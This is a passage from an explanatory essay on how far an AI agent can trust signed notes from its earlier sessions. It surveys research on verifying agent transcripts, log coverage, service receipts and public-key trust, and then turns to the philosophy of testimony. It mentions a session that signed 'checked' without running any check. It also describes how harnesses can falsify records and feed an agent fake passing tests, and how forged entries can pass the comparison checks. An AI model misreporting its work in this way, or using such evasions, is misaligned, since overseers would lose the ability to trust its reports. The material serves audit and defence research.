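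A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record item by item, where an item is a piece of the model's text, the arguments of a tool call, or a tool's output. It looks for omissions, which are items in the ledger that are missing from the record, and for inventions or rewrites, which are items in the record that are missing from the ledger. The researchers call the second search the reverse check. Both searches are needed because the reverse check alone would miss a reply that the harness left out, and the first search alone would miss a sentence that it added.

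Harnesses also legitimately write some text that they never send to the model, such as a notice that the run has ended, so the reverse check needs a short list of exemptions. The researchers define each exemption by the structure of the record and never by its wording, which a forger could imitate.

| Records | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Aider, falsified while running | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
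| Five harnesses with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with GPT-5.5 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The 84 runs in the third row are the best evidence, because the researchers fixed all their rules before any of those records existed. For the second row, they wrote some of the exemptions after reading the records. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the check would have flagged 37 clean records. The 52 in the last row also includes a correction made afterwards, because the registered scoring script could not read one harness's database export properly and would have given 47.

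A check that flags nothing may be too lax, so the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different run, and the check flagged all 199. Finding no false alarms in 84 records is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, by the usual 95% bound for independent trials. In those runs the reverse check caught 35 of 36 inventions and rewrites. Even at a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, a finding would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 28, three times the ratio for an objection from the most discriminating reader.

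The search for omissions did report gaps in 15 of the 84 clean records. The gaps were tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped, so the reports were correct. Such a finding shows that the record is incomplete, but not that anybody tampered with it.

The researchers also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger's contents, and asked it to add inventions that would pass the checks. All 65 attempts that used new wording failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record succeeded, because the check tests only whether a sentence appears in the ledger, not how often. A stricter version lets each ledger entry match only one item. After a one-line repair, this version caught all 50 attempts in a further round, though it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

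For the backup note, a ledger of this kind would expose the session that signed "checked" without running a check, because the environment side would show no process that could have done the checking. It would also preserve Tuesday's warning about the unreadable disk if somebody deleted it from the agent's files. But it would not reveal the folder that the backup program skipped, because the program ran and reported success, and the ledger would correctly record that. As Dai and colleagues point out, a record of the model's words shows only that the model produced them, not that they are true.

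### When the model receives the same false output

A ledger of the model's traffic can contain false information if the harness misinforms the model. To create this situation, the researchers added code to mini-swe-agent, a smaller relative of SWE-agent, that replaced a failing test's output with a passing result before it reached the model or the record. In the 11 of 14 runs where the replacement occurred, the model side of the ledger and the harness's record agreed, but both were wrong.

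The environment side of the ledger had logged the test's real exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, and it showed that the test had failed. Comparing this code with the recorded pass exposed the deception in all 11 runs and raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary ones.

In two of the sabotaged runs, the fault was still there at the end. Claude Sonnet 5 reported this correctly when it read only the harness's records, but reported both faults fixed when it also had the ledger. Two runs prove little, but the ledger gave the model a second copy of a false line, and the model may have taken the copy for confirmation.

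Dai and colleagues state several limits:

- The exit code shows that a process failed, but not what it printed. The harness never sends the last tool output of a run back to the model, so if it rewrites that output, the exit code is the only evidence. The one rewrite that the checks missed in the 84 runs was of this kind.
- The reverse check does not read the prompts that a harness writes, so a forger could put an invention there.
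- Whoever operates the computer could rewrite the ledger. For the 84 runs, the researchers obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls, and these matched the ledger exactly. In the later runs, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. Without an outside copy, the comparison shows only that two records held by the same operator are consistent.
- The study covers five harnesses, one operator and tasks of at most seven minutes, which is far shorter than the working life of an agent that relies on memories.

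### Two histories with the same log

Better seals and more careful readers could not have closed this gap. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves why this is so for claims about everything an agent did, such as "a person approves every external email".

In their example, a firm's agent emails documents to people outside the firm. The firm's policy requires a grant for each external email with an attachment. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment, and a person has to approve it before the agent sends the email. The agent logs its own actions, an authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs every delivery. An auditor checks the claim that every such email in March had a grant, and can find that the records support it, contradict it, or leave it undecidable. A rule for reaching these verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported"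 for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

An agent could sign identical logs in two different histories of March. In one, it sends emails A and B, both with grants, and logs them. In the other, it also sends email C without a grant, but logs only A and B. A rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent C, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

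The proof holds however the agent protects its log. Signatures and hash chains cover only what the agent entered, and it never entered email C. Depositing copies of its latest digest with an outsider wouldn't help either, because email C would not affect the digest. In general, if somebody could add a violation to any possible history without changing the independent records, no sound rule that relies on those records can classify the claim as supported.

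*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier framework on which Zhao and colleagues build, grades a log's integrity separately from its coverage. The integrity scale runs from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to signed logs. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that the log contains. A signed log that contains three of the four emails an agent sent has the highest integrity grade and 75% coverage. Nobody could calculate the 75% from the log alone, because the total number of emails has to come from another source.

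A log can also record an action in too little detail to be useful. Nian and colleagues give the example of an entry that shows an agent queried a database, but not what it asked or what came back. They prove that if every relevant entry lacks a field that a policy refers to, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. For example, if a log records that a backup ran but no entry lists the folders, nobody can tell from the log whether every folder was copied.

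### Three logged emails and four delivered

Zhao and colleagues constructed a teaching example, without running an agent, in which the agent's signed log verifies and contains three external emails with attachments, while the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. Comparing the records reveals a discrepancy that the signature could not, but it doesn't yet show that the agent broke the policy. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server holds no grant for this email, but the policy didn't require one if a person sent it. The verdict on the email stays "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it. A gateway record of which program submitted each email might settle the question.

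Another email in the example, sent to a press address on 6 March, is enough to refute the claim. The agent's log records this email and a user's click confirming it in the agent's own chat window, but lists no grant for it. The gateway confirms the delivery. The server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant that covers the email. So the agent sent at least one email without a grant, and the claim about March is false even if every other record is lost.

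One violation is enough to refute the claim because the claim covers every email. To support it, the auditor has to rule out violations across the whole month, which requires records that would have shown them. The refutation here relies on a missing grant, so it works only because the server's log is complete for that email. For another email, the server had lost its log for the relevant hour. The auditor finds no grant for that email either, but somebody may have approved it, so the verdict is "undecidable".

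Zhao and colleagues assume in their proof of the refutation that the agent and its team may omit actions from the log but never invent any. The falsified aider records show that a harness can also invent entries. The assumption is safer here than in general, because an agent that wants to look compliant has no reason to invent a violation. In the press case, the gateway also confirms the delivery, so the auditor relies on the agent's entry only to show that the agent sent the email, rather than someone else with access to the account.

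A sound rule must never be wrong, but an agent that works with credences can still learn something from a log. If the claim is true, the log will show no violation. If it is false, the log will show none only if every violation is missing from it, which has probability m. A log without violations therefore favors the claim by a likelihood ratio of 1/m. This ratio is 2 if m is 0.5, and 50 if m is 0.02. The agent in the backup case, starting from an even prior, needs a ratio of 50 before it may delete anything. A signature helps keep m low by stopping other people from altering entries unnoticed, but it does nothing about violations that the signer never recorded.

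### Receipts from the services an agent calls

A mail gateway can act as a second writer because the email passes through it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes extending this to every service an agent uses. In its protocol, Sello, a service that receives a call from an agent writes a short receipt of the call and its result. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and submits it to a public append-only log. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to the agent's access token, checks the signatures, and decrypts the contents. An agent with full control of its own files still couldn't forge a receipt, because it doesn't have the service's key.

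Figuera measured under half a millisecond of computing time per receipt, not counting the delay in reaching a public log. Each receipt takes up less than half a kilobyte because it contains only digests of what the agent sent and received. An owner who wants to know whether the right file reached the storage company therefore needs a copy of the file to compare with the digest. A receipt from that company would expose a session that claimed an upload it never made, but would not show that the session had left a folder out of the upload.

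Receipts are only as trustworthy as the services that sign them. Figuera assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest, and accepts that if all of them collude with the agent's operator, the owner can't detect what they invent together. Collusion is harder when an action involves several services. A real purchase might leave receipts from a shop, a bank and a delivery company, so a shop's receipt without the other two is suspicious. Figuera offers this check as an extra precaution, not a guarantee. Having one honest service also protects the owner less than it might seem to, because a service can vouch only for the calls it received, so an honest bank can't expose a false receipt for a file upload.

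If an owner finds no receipts, the agent may have done nothing, or it may have acted without calling any service that issues receipts. The ratio 1/m applies again, where m is now the chance that an agent that acted would leave no receipt. Figuera reports that no service had adopted the protocol in 2026. As long as that remains true, m is 1, and an empty log is no evidence about whether the agent acted. If most services issued receipts, an empty log would be good evidence that the agent had not used them, but it would still be no evidence about whether the agent had deleted files on its own computer.

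Figuera suggests that a few chosen services could publish a regular signal, or heartbeat, whether or not the agent calls them. If the heartbeats stopped during a session, the owner would know that something was blocking messages. The agent's operator might be able to block the heartbeats too, so Figuera suggests sending some directly to the owner. Even an unbroken series of heartbeats shows only that receipts could have reached the log, not that the agent's actions would have produced any.

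Like the selective colleague in the last section, the log's operator might also return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would verify. Figuera lists three remedies. The log could sign a statement that its answer is complete, the owner could download the whole log and search it, or services could send each receipt to several logs. The present version of Sello has none of them.

### Fixing the expected set in advance

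*ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) proposes a way to detect missing records in experiments on AI agents, where a researcher might be tempted to drop unfavorable runs. Before an experiment starts, the researcher signs a manifest listing every planned run. Each run must then produce a signed receipt, and a program compares the receipts with the manifest.

In their test, the manifest listed 30 simulated sales between a buyer and a seller. With all 30 receipts, the program passed the experiment as complete. When Zhu and Chang withheld the last receipt, the other 29 still formed a valid hash chain, just as Monday's note does when Tuesday's is missing. But because the manifest listed 30, the program returned "inconclusive coverage" and did not support claims that depended on the full set.

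Zhu and Chang also define when a set of evidence is sufficient for a claim. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be any two possible runs, φ(τ) the evidence that a run leaves, and c(τ) the truth about the claim in that run. The evidence is sufficient if:

φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) ⟹ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂)

Evidence is sufficient for a claim only if no two runs leave the same evidence but differ on the claim. The agent's log alone fails this test, because the two histories of March leave the same log. Zhu and Chang applied the test to 12 kinds of claim about their sales. Transcripts with reported outcomes were sufficient for none of them. Ordinary signed receipts were also sufficient for none, because they left out facts such as the buyer's private valuation. Their full format was sufficient for all 12, but they had designed it for those claims.

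A manifest covers only what somebody puts in it. If the researcher runs a hundred trials privately and then lists 30 new ones, the program cannot detect the hundred. Zhu and Chang therefore attach a notice to every pass saying that it applies only within the committed set. An agent could still use the method for its memories. If a session signs a list of ten planned restore tests before it starts, later sessions can notice that only seven results are on file, provided the list survives.

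### What independence requires

A second writer helps because a falsehood or gap goes unnoticed only if it affects both records. Suppose the harness and the second writer each miss a given event 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both records lack the event only 1% of the time. If the second writer copies from the harness, it repeats every omission, and both records lack the event 10% of the time. The two writers therefore need the same kind of independence as the witnesses discussed earlier.

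A second record can expose a false or incomplete one only if the party under examination can't alter the second record or bypass its writer when acting. In the first runs by Dai and colleagues, the harness inherited the login details for the ledger's database and could have inserted false entries, though none of the five harnesses did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave each writer a separate login and confined the harness to a network whose only exit led through the logging program.

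The second writer also needs to observe the events itself. If it is only controlled separately, its record is protected from tampering but can still contain false information that it was given. Mini-swe-agent did not control the model side of the ledger, but it passed along the test results, so the model side recorded a false result exactly as received. The environment side observed the test process directly.

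Separate keys do not prove that separate parties were involved. Zhu and Chang used different keys for signing the manifest, signing the receipts and reading the private evidence, but they acknowledge that one operator held them all. Someone who checked the signatures would see several names and still be relying on one party. Zhao and colleagues treat the teams that run the mail gateway and the authorization server as independent of the team that runs the agent, although all three may work for the same firm. That is reasonable for checking whether the agent followed the firm's policy, but less so if the firm's management is under suspicion, since management could give orders to all three teams.

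Finally, somebody has to compare the records, and the records must share enough information for their entries to be paired. In the March example, one email lacked the identifier that links the agent's entry to the server's, which made the two entries harder to pair.

By these standards, a later session that reads the backup note and signs "confirmed" underneath is not a second writer, even if it uses a different key, because it has observed only the note. The storage company's upload log would qualify if the earlier session couldn't edit it. A restore test by a separate program that reads the backup disk directly would also qualify.

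## Why should the agent trust the key?

The calculations of a and b assumed that the key belongs to the signer and that nobody else has used it. The message-meaning rule requires the same premise, and the agent has to supply it. In the backup case, the agent's files contain a public key labelled as the earlier session's. If somebody else generated that key, a valid signature shows only that that person signed the note.

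Maurer's *Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure* (1996) calls Bob's public key authentic if Bob generated it "and therefore" only he knows the matching private key. But someone could steal the private key, so the fact that Bob generated the public key doesn't guarantee that only he knows the private one.

### Certificates, chains and trust roots

The most direct way to check a key is to ask its owner. Alice can telephone Bob, recognise his voice and have him read out the digest of his key. Maurer suggests that a cautious policy might cap her confidence at 0.95 after such a call and allow more if she had seen Bob's passport. An agent can't telephone a session that has ended, so it usually has to rely on what other parties say about the key.

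A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain party. Web browsers use certificates to tell whether they have reached the real site, and the companies that issue them are called certificate authorities. Maurer's rule for using a certificate has three premises:

Alice believes X's key is authentic, Alice trusts X to certify keys, and X has certified Y's key ⟹ Alice believes Y's key is authentic

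If Y has certified Bob's key, and Alice also trusts Y to certify keys, she can apply the rule again and accept Bob's key. The certificates then form a chain from X to Bob.

Each use of the rule requires a key that Alice already accepts. She may accept that key because of another certificate, but that certificate requires another key. The chain can't go on forever, because nobody has endless certificates, and looping back to an earlier key proves nothing (for reasons given below). It therefore has to stop at a trust root, which is a key, register or device that Alice accepts without further proof. Browsers come with a list of root keys that their makers chose. An agent's root might be a key that a developer built into its harness.

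Alice can still have reasons to accept a root, such as knowing who installed it and how. These reasons are facts about people and equipment, and another signature can't replace them.

### How doubt about the key limits the evidence

Let g be the agent's credence that only the intended signer controls the key. Suppose that if this is false, an impostor wrote the note and would have written "X" whether or not X was true. With a and b as the signer's chances of signing "X" when it is true and when it is false, the likelihood ratio becomes:

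(ga + 1 − g) / (gb + 1 − g)

With g = 0.9, a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 0.955/0.145, or about 6.6. This raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.87, compared with 0.95 when the agent was sure of the key. The formula is the same as for unsigned notes, with 1 − g in place of the share of planted notes, so a signature helps only to the extent that the agent is surer of the key than it would be of an unsigned note's origin.

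A perfect signer has a = 1 and b = 0, which gives the maximum possible ratio, 1/(1 − g). At g = 0.9, this maximum is 10.

| Signer | a | b | Ratio at g = 0.9 | At g = 0.99 | At g = 0.999 | At g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | no limit |
| Very careful | 0.95 | 0.001 | 9.5 | 86 | 475 | 950 |
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.05 | 6.6 | 16 | 18.6 | 19 |
| Careless | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

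Protecting the key better, like signing itself, helps most when the signer is good. An agent that starts from an even prior needs a ratio of 50 to justify deleting the originals, so even a note from the very careful signer is enough only if g is at least 0.98.

The ceiling also applies to any number of notes signed with the same key, because an impostor who holds the key can sign them all. If the ordinary signer's notes are independent given the facts, two notes saying "X" have a combined ratio of 8.9 at g = 0.9, and ten have a ratio of 6.4. The ratio falls because an impostor always writes "X", whereas the ordinary signer fails to report one good backup in twenty, so a long unbroken run begins to look slightly more like the impostor's work.

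An impostor could also be more dangerous than the formula assumes. An impostor who wanted the data destroyed might write "X" only when there was no good backup. The 1 − g then drops out of the numerator, the ratio for the ordinary signer falls to 5.9, and the ceiling falls to g/(1 − g), which is 9.

An agent that doubts the key can blame a surprising note on either the signer or a forger. If X has a prior of 0.01, the signer would sign "X" about 6% of the time and a forger always would. Reading a signed "X" then lowers the agent's credence that only the signer controls the key from 0.9 to 0.35, so it should also trust every other note signed with that key less.

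### Maurer's model

Maurer's paper shows how an agent might arrive at a value for g. Alice gives each statement she starts from a number between 0 and 1, and her confidence in Bob's key is the probability that the statements that hold are enough to derive its authenticity. In his first example, she has confidence of 0.9 that X's key is authentic and 0.7 that X is trustworthy as a certifier, and X's certificate for Bob's key carries a confidence of 0.8. She needs all three, and they are independent, so she multiplies:

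0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504

If Alice used 0.504 as her g, the ceiling would be about 2, so even a perfect signer's note could at most double the odds. Maurer chose low figures to make the effects visible. But three figures of 0.99 multiply to about 0.97, which gives a ceiling of about 34. That is still too low to justify the deletion when the prior odds are even.

Using Maurer's figure as g is cautious because the figure measures whether Alice has sound grounds for accepting Bob's key, and the key might be authentic even if every certificate for it is worthless.

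Alice can raise her confidence in Bob's key by finding a separate path to it. If she also has a path through Y with a confidence of 0.612, and the two paths share nothing, both fail with probability 0.496 × 0.388, so her confidence rises to 0.81. Adding a certificate from X for Y's key raises it only to 0.825, because no new party is involved. A third independent path, with a confidence of 0.8 in each of its parts, would raise it from 0.81 to 0.906.

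Two paths to a key can depend on the same certifier. Maurer changes the example so that X and Y both certify Z's key, and only Z certifies Bob's. Alice's confidence falls to 0.537 because both paths now depend on Z's honesty and on Z's one certificate. He also warns that certifiers may be linked in ways the chain doesn't show. Two that belong to the same organisation, for example, may be untrustworthy together. His model can account for this only if Alice knows about the correlation and specifies it.

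Maurer separates the authenticity of a key from trust in its owner. One party may recommend another as a trustworthy certifier without knowing the other's key. This trust covers only certifying keys and recommending other certifiers, so Alice may be nearly certain of Bob's key and have no opinion about whether he tells the truth about backups. The g formula similarly separates the two, with g for the key and a and b for what its owner says.

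Later work treats a key's authenticity like any other uncertain claim. Kohlas and Maurer, in *Confidence Valuation in a Public-Key Infrastructure Based on Uncertain Evidence*, describe it as a hypothesis to be judged on the available evidence. Josang (1999), in *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Certification Chains*, argues that subjective trust is the only possible measure of a key's authenticity. Two agents with different evidence could then reasonably hold different values of g for the same key.

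### DigiNotar

In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued certificates that bound well-known names, including google.com, to the wrong keys. According to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*, the google.com certificate allowed the attacker to impersonate Google to any browser that trusted it. The impersonator also had to redirect traffic meant for Google. Mikko (2011) pointed out in *DigiNotar Hacked by Black.Spook and Iranian Hackers* that a government or an internet provider can do this. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, cites findings that somebody used false certificates for almost two months to eavesdrop on email and web browsing in Iran.

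Browsers had DigiNotar's real key on their lists of trusted keys, and its signatures on the false certificates were valid, so the attacker didn't need to break the signature scheme. The premise of Maurer's rule that failed was "Alice trusts X to certify keys". A browser user could not have detected this by checking the signature again.

Fox-IT, a Dutch security company, found in its final investigation that the attacker had controlled all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers and altered log files to hide the intrusion, SecurityWeek reported. The records that should have shown which certificates were false were on machines the attacker controlled. The investigators counted 531 fraudulent certificates but thought that others might exist, and DigiNotar could not guarantee that it had revoked them all, according to International Business Times' *DigiNotar Hackers Used 'Advanced Tools' for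 Intrusion, Report Says*.

Rejecting the known false certificates isn't enough when nobody has a full list of them. The safe response is to stop accepting any of the authority's signatures, even though this also rejects its genuine certificates. An agent whose root has failed this way should likewise lower g for every key it accepted through that root, including keys nobody has reported as false.

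### Nikon's Z6III

A key can also sign things it shouldn't while its rightful owner still holds it. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Nikon (2025) said this would enable users "to prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera". Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) described how a photographer, Adam Horshack, had bypassed this safeguard.

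Horshack owned two Z6IIIs and had enabled signing on only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!", then moved the memory card to the signing camera. That camera has a multiple exposure mode, which lays one picture over another and lets the user choose the first from the card. Horshack chose the graphic and took the second picture with the lens cap on. The black frame added nothing visible, so the combined image was just the graphic. The camera signed it, and it passed a check by an online verification tool.

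He later did the same with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, after converting it to Nikon's raw format. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* also calls the method a misuse of the multiple exposure function. Nikon had said in August that the camera would not attach this information to images edited in the camera, but its software still signed overlaid images.

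This fault differs from DigiNotar's because nobody stole a key and the certificate correctly identified the camera. An agent could raise b, because the camera signed "taken with this camera" when that was false. It could instead lower g, because an outsider could in effect use the key by feeding pictures to the camera. Either choice is defensible, but doing both would count the same fault twice.

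Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. In an email quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the company wrote that the credentials on existing images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Genuine photographs lost their credentials along with the false ones, because the signatures gave no way to tell them apart. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's online service.

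Horshack also found that the available verification tools did not check by default whether a certificate had been revoked, so his false images still passed. They failed once he turned the check on. Two tools could therefore disagree about the same file because of a setting, even if both did the cryptography correctly. Nikon promised to announce when the service resumed. The list of changes to the camera's software in *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (Nikon Rumors, October 2026) does not mention the signing function.

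Other camera makers have tried to reduce what can go wrong before a photo is signed. Sony's Camera Verify service, which opened to individual photographers in December 2026, uses depth measurements to check that the camera photographed a solid object and not a screen or a print, according to Mynavi News' *ソニー、写真が実際にカメラで撮影されたことを証明する「Camera Verify」。個人でも利用可能に* (2026). But Canon warns that the signed capture time comes from the camera's own clock and may be wrong.

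### One store for the key, the record and the check

The agent with the backup note may have less protection than a browser user. Its public key and its notes are probably in the same store, and the program that checks signatures may be there too. Somebody who can write to that store can forge a note without the earlier session's private key. He can generate a new key pair, replace the stored public key with the new one, write "The backup was completed and checked" and sign it. The signature will be valid because the agent will check it against the replacement key.

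Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody has taken over the store. Then g can't exceed 0.95, and the ceiling is 20, no matter how long the key is or how many notes the agent finds. If the public key were kept in a separate place with its own, independent 5% risk, an intruder would have to take over both places to substitute a key. The chance of that is 0.0025, which would raise the ceiling to 400. But if there is a 1% chance that a single attack, or a single dishonest operator, could alter both places, the ceiling is at most 100, because the shared risk sets the limit, as in Maurer's example with Z.

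The agent's belief also depends on how it learns that the signature is valid. A language model typically calls a tool to check the signature, then reads a line of text such as "signature valid". That line comes from another party and is usually unsigned. The harness could have changed it before the model read it, as the altered mini-swe-agent did with test results.

The agent can allow for this by asking how often the tool would report "valid" for a planted note. Take the earlier pile in which a fifth of the notes are planted, and suppose that the tool passes every genuine note:

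| Planted notes reported as valid | Credence that a "valid" note is the signer's | Ceiling on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | no limit |
| 1 in 100 | 0.998 | 401 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.976 | 41 |
| All | 0.8 | 5 |

In the bottom row, the tool's report adds no evidence, so the agent should trust the memory no more than it would an unsigned note. A tool might belong in that row because an intruder rewrote it or because it always prints "valid" after an internal error.

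The agent can test for some of these faults by changing one letter of the note and checking whether the tool now reports "invalid". This will catch a tool that accepts everything, but not one that wrongly accepts a particular forged note, or one that does the arithmetic correctly with the wrong public key. It would help if the tool also reported which key it used and whether it checked for revocation, since "valid" may not reveal either. The agent would still be relying on the tool for these details, though it could compare them with what another tool reports.

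### A key that vouches for itself

An agent that doubts the key may find a note in its own files that reads "This key belongs to you, and it is safe," signed with that key. The signature would be equally valid if an impostor with the key had written the note, and an impostor would have good reason to write it. The agent can use the note as evidence that the key is genuine only if it already assumes that the key is genuine.

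Philosophers call a subtler version of this mistake bootstrapping. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver who trusts her petrol gauge without ever having checked it. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right this time. After many such readings she concludes that the gauge is reliable, but a broken gauge would have given her the same record of success. Vogel used the case against the view that a belief is knowledge whenever a reliable process produced it, because even if the gauge is reliable, she has not found out that it is. Stewart Cohen later called the general difficulty the problem of easy knowledge.

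If an agent goes through 400 old notes, finds that each verifies with the key, and concludes each time that the key correctly identified the earlier session, it may end up confident in the key, but it is reasoning as the driver does. All 400 notes would also verify if an impostor had replaced the key and re-signed them. The result has probability 1 whether the key is genuine or the impostor's, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The agent has learned that the same key signed all the notes, but nothing about who holds it.

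Maurer gives a formal example of the loop. Alice has X's authentic key but no reason to trust X. She trusts Y, but knows Y's key only through a certificate from X. She then finds a recommendation of X that appears to be signed by Y. Maurer's rules don't let her accept Y's key, because she would have to trust X first, and her only reason to trust X is a recommendation she can't verify without Y's key. A dishonest X could have made up a key for Y, certified it and written the recommendation himself.

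He also advises parties not to certify keys they have authenticated only through other people's certificates. An agent's sessions could easily break this rule if each one signs "key checked" after only reading in the files that the key is good.

An agent can sometimes get evidence about the key by checking the signed notes against another source. Suppose a note describes a file that an impostor couldn't have read, and the agent opens the file and finds the description correct. The earlier session would probably have described it correctly, while an impostor would have had to guess. The check doesn't help if the impostor could also read the file, or copied an accurate note from the earlier session and signed it again.

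### An independent copy of the key

The agent can check the public key against a copy that didn't come from the memory store. The operator might publish a copy on a separate website, or a developer might put one in the agent's fixed instructions. An Ed25519 public key, a common type, is only 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters, so a language model can compare two copies by reading them, although it can't practically verify a signature that way.

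Suppose g is 0.9 and the agent worries only that someone has substituted the key in the store. If the key is right, the two copies will match. If an intruder substituted it, the copies will match only if he also changed the second one, which the agent thinks has a probability of 0.05. A match multiplies the odds that the key is right by 20, from 9 to 180, and raises g to 0.994. The ordinary signer's note then has a ratio of 17 instead of 6.6, close to the 19 it would have if the key were certain.

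A matching copy of the public key does not show whether the private key was stolen, because a thief's signatures verify against the same public key. If half of the agent's doubt is about theft, a match raises g only to 0.945 and the ratio for the ordinary signer's note only to 9.3. To reduce the remaining doubt, the agent needs evidence about who could have used the private key, such as whether it was stored in a file that any program on the computer could read or in a device that never releases it.

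A mismatch is informative too, but it doesn't show which copy is wrong. The owner may have replaced the key for a good reason and forgotten to update the website. Until somebody explains the difference, the agent should treat notes signed with the disputed key as little better than unsigned ones and keep the originals.

The second copy has to reach the agent by a route that whoever controls the memory store can't alter. If one operator writes the agent's instructions, runs the store and supplies the verification tool, matching copies protect against an outsider who broke into the store but not against the operator.

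## Does it matter that the signer was the agent's own earlier self?

Suppose the agent compares its public key with the operator's separate copy and finds that they match. The agent is now nearly certain that its own earlier session wrote the backup note. So far it has treated that session as a witness with some rate of error, but people rarely treat their own memories this way. A woman who remembers locking her front door believes that it is locked, without first working out how often such memories have been wrong.

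The choice between these attitudes can decide what the agent does. Suppose that on Monday the earlier session restored every file, compared each one with the original and ended with a well-founded credence of 0.999 that the backup was good. If the agent may carry on with that belief as a person carries on with a memory, its credence is 0.999, which is enough to justify deleting the originals. If the note is a witness's report with a likelihood ratio of 19, an even prior rises only to 0.95, which is not enough. (Both figures assume that nothing has happened to the disk since Monday.)

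### Taking someone's word

Philosophers agree that people learn a great deal from testimony, but they disagree about how and when, as Gelfert (2018) explains in *Testimony*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists try to justify trust in testimony by other means, such as perception, memory and induction. Anti-reductionists think testimony is a source of warrant in its own right.

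David Hume, the best-known reductionist, wrote that our trust in testimony comes from "our observation of the veracity of human testimony" (quoted in Rebus Community's *Social Epistemology*). People notice that reports usually match the facts, so they expect the next one to do the same. This view appeals mainly because speakers can lie and make mistakes, and a hearer who needs no grounds for belief will believe a liar as readily as an honest speaker.

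The usual objection to demanding reasons for believing testimony is that nobody has checked enough reports, since most of the facts a person could check them against came from other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists this objection under the name "insufficient inductive base". Elizabeth Fricker answered that a hearer only has to show that this speaker is probably sincere and competent on this subject, not that testimony in general is reliable. The hearer can judge that by watching for signs of insincerity or incompetence.

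For a reductionist, a signature is valuable because it lets an agent use the signer's track record to judge a particular note, even though the agent can't watch the writer for signs of nervousness. But an agent with a single signed note and no track record for the signer has little evidence to apply.

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought that people need no such evidence to start believing others. Children believe what adults tell them before they can assess anyone's reliability, and a child who waited for evidence would never learn the language needed to weigh it. In 1993 Tyler Burge defended this default entitlement. He argued that a person may accept a claim she understands when somebody presents it as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to, because an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source and rational sources are generally a guide to the truth.

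Burge's entitlement covers unsigned notes as well as signed ones. A signature helps by removing a reason for doubt, since an agent that knows strangers can write to its files has grounds to suspect any unsigned note. The entitlement also doesn't settle how strongly to believe the note. A source that is merely better than chance has a ratio of about 2, and deleting the originals requires 50, so even a follower of Reid can believe the note and keep the originals. A further problem arises when a program prints "backup completed" at the end of every run, because the sentence is intelligible but nobody has judged it to be true.

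The third position is the assurance view, which Nickel describes as holding that a hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker because the speaker, in telling her something, assures her of it. Richard Moran, its most prominent defender, contrasts telling with evidence such as a footprint or a photograph, which is informative whatever anyone intended. A speaker who tells somebody something gives her word and takes responsibility for its truth. This explains why someone can complain to a speaker who misled her, but not to an inaccurate thermometer.

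People have long signed documents to take responsibility for them, and a digital signature makes it hard for the signer to deny having signed. But when software signs every file on saving, the signature doesn't express a commitment to what the file says, and a session that has ended can't answer for its note. Jennifer Lackey raised a more general difficulty. An eavesdropper hears the same words as the person addressed and seems just as well placed to learn from them, even though nobody has assured him of anything. If so, a speaker's responsibility matters to belief mainly because it makes her more careful, which the agent has already counted in a and b.

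### Sherlock and Clouseau

Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, defends an account of testimony that suits reductionists but leaves room for a default entitlement. On this account, a hearer first learns that the speaker says p. To be justified in believing p, she also needs justification for thinking the speaker sincere and reliable, which she may have by default or from evidence. Her justification doesn't depend on whether the speaker had good grounds.

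Barnett argues for this with two sources. Sherlock tells a hearer that p, and Clouseau tells her that q, an unrelated claim. Sherlock has good grounds and Clouseau has none, but nothing she knows favours either man. Some philosophers think that justification passes from speaker to hearer, so that she is justified in believing p but not q. Barnett's argument against them has four steps:

1. If she ought not to believe q, she ought to withhold belief from q.
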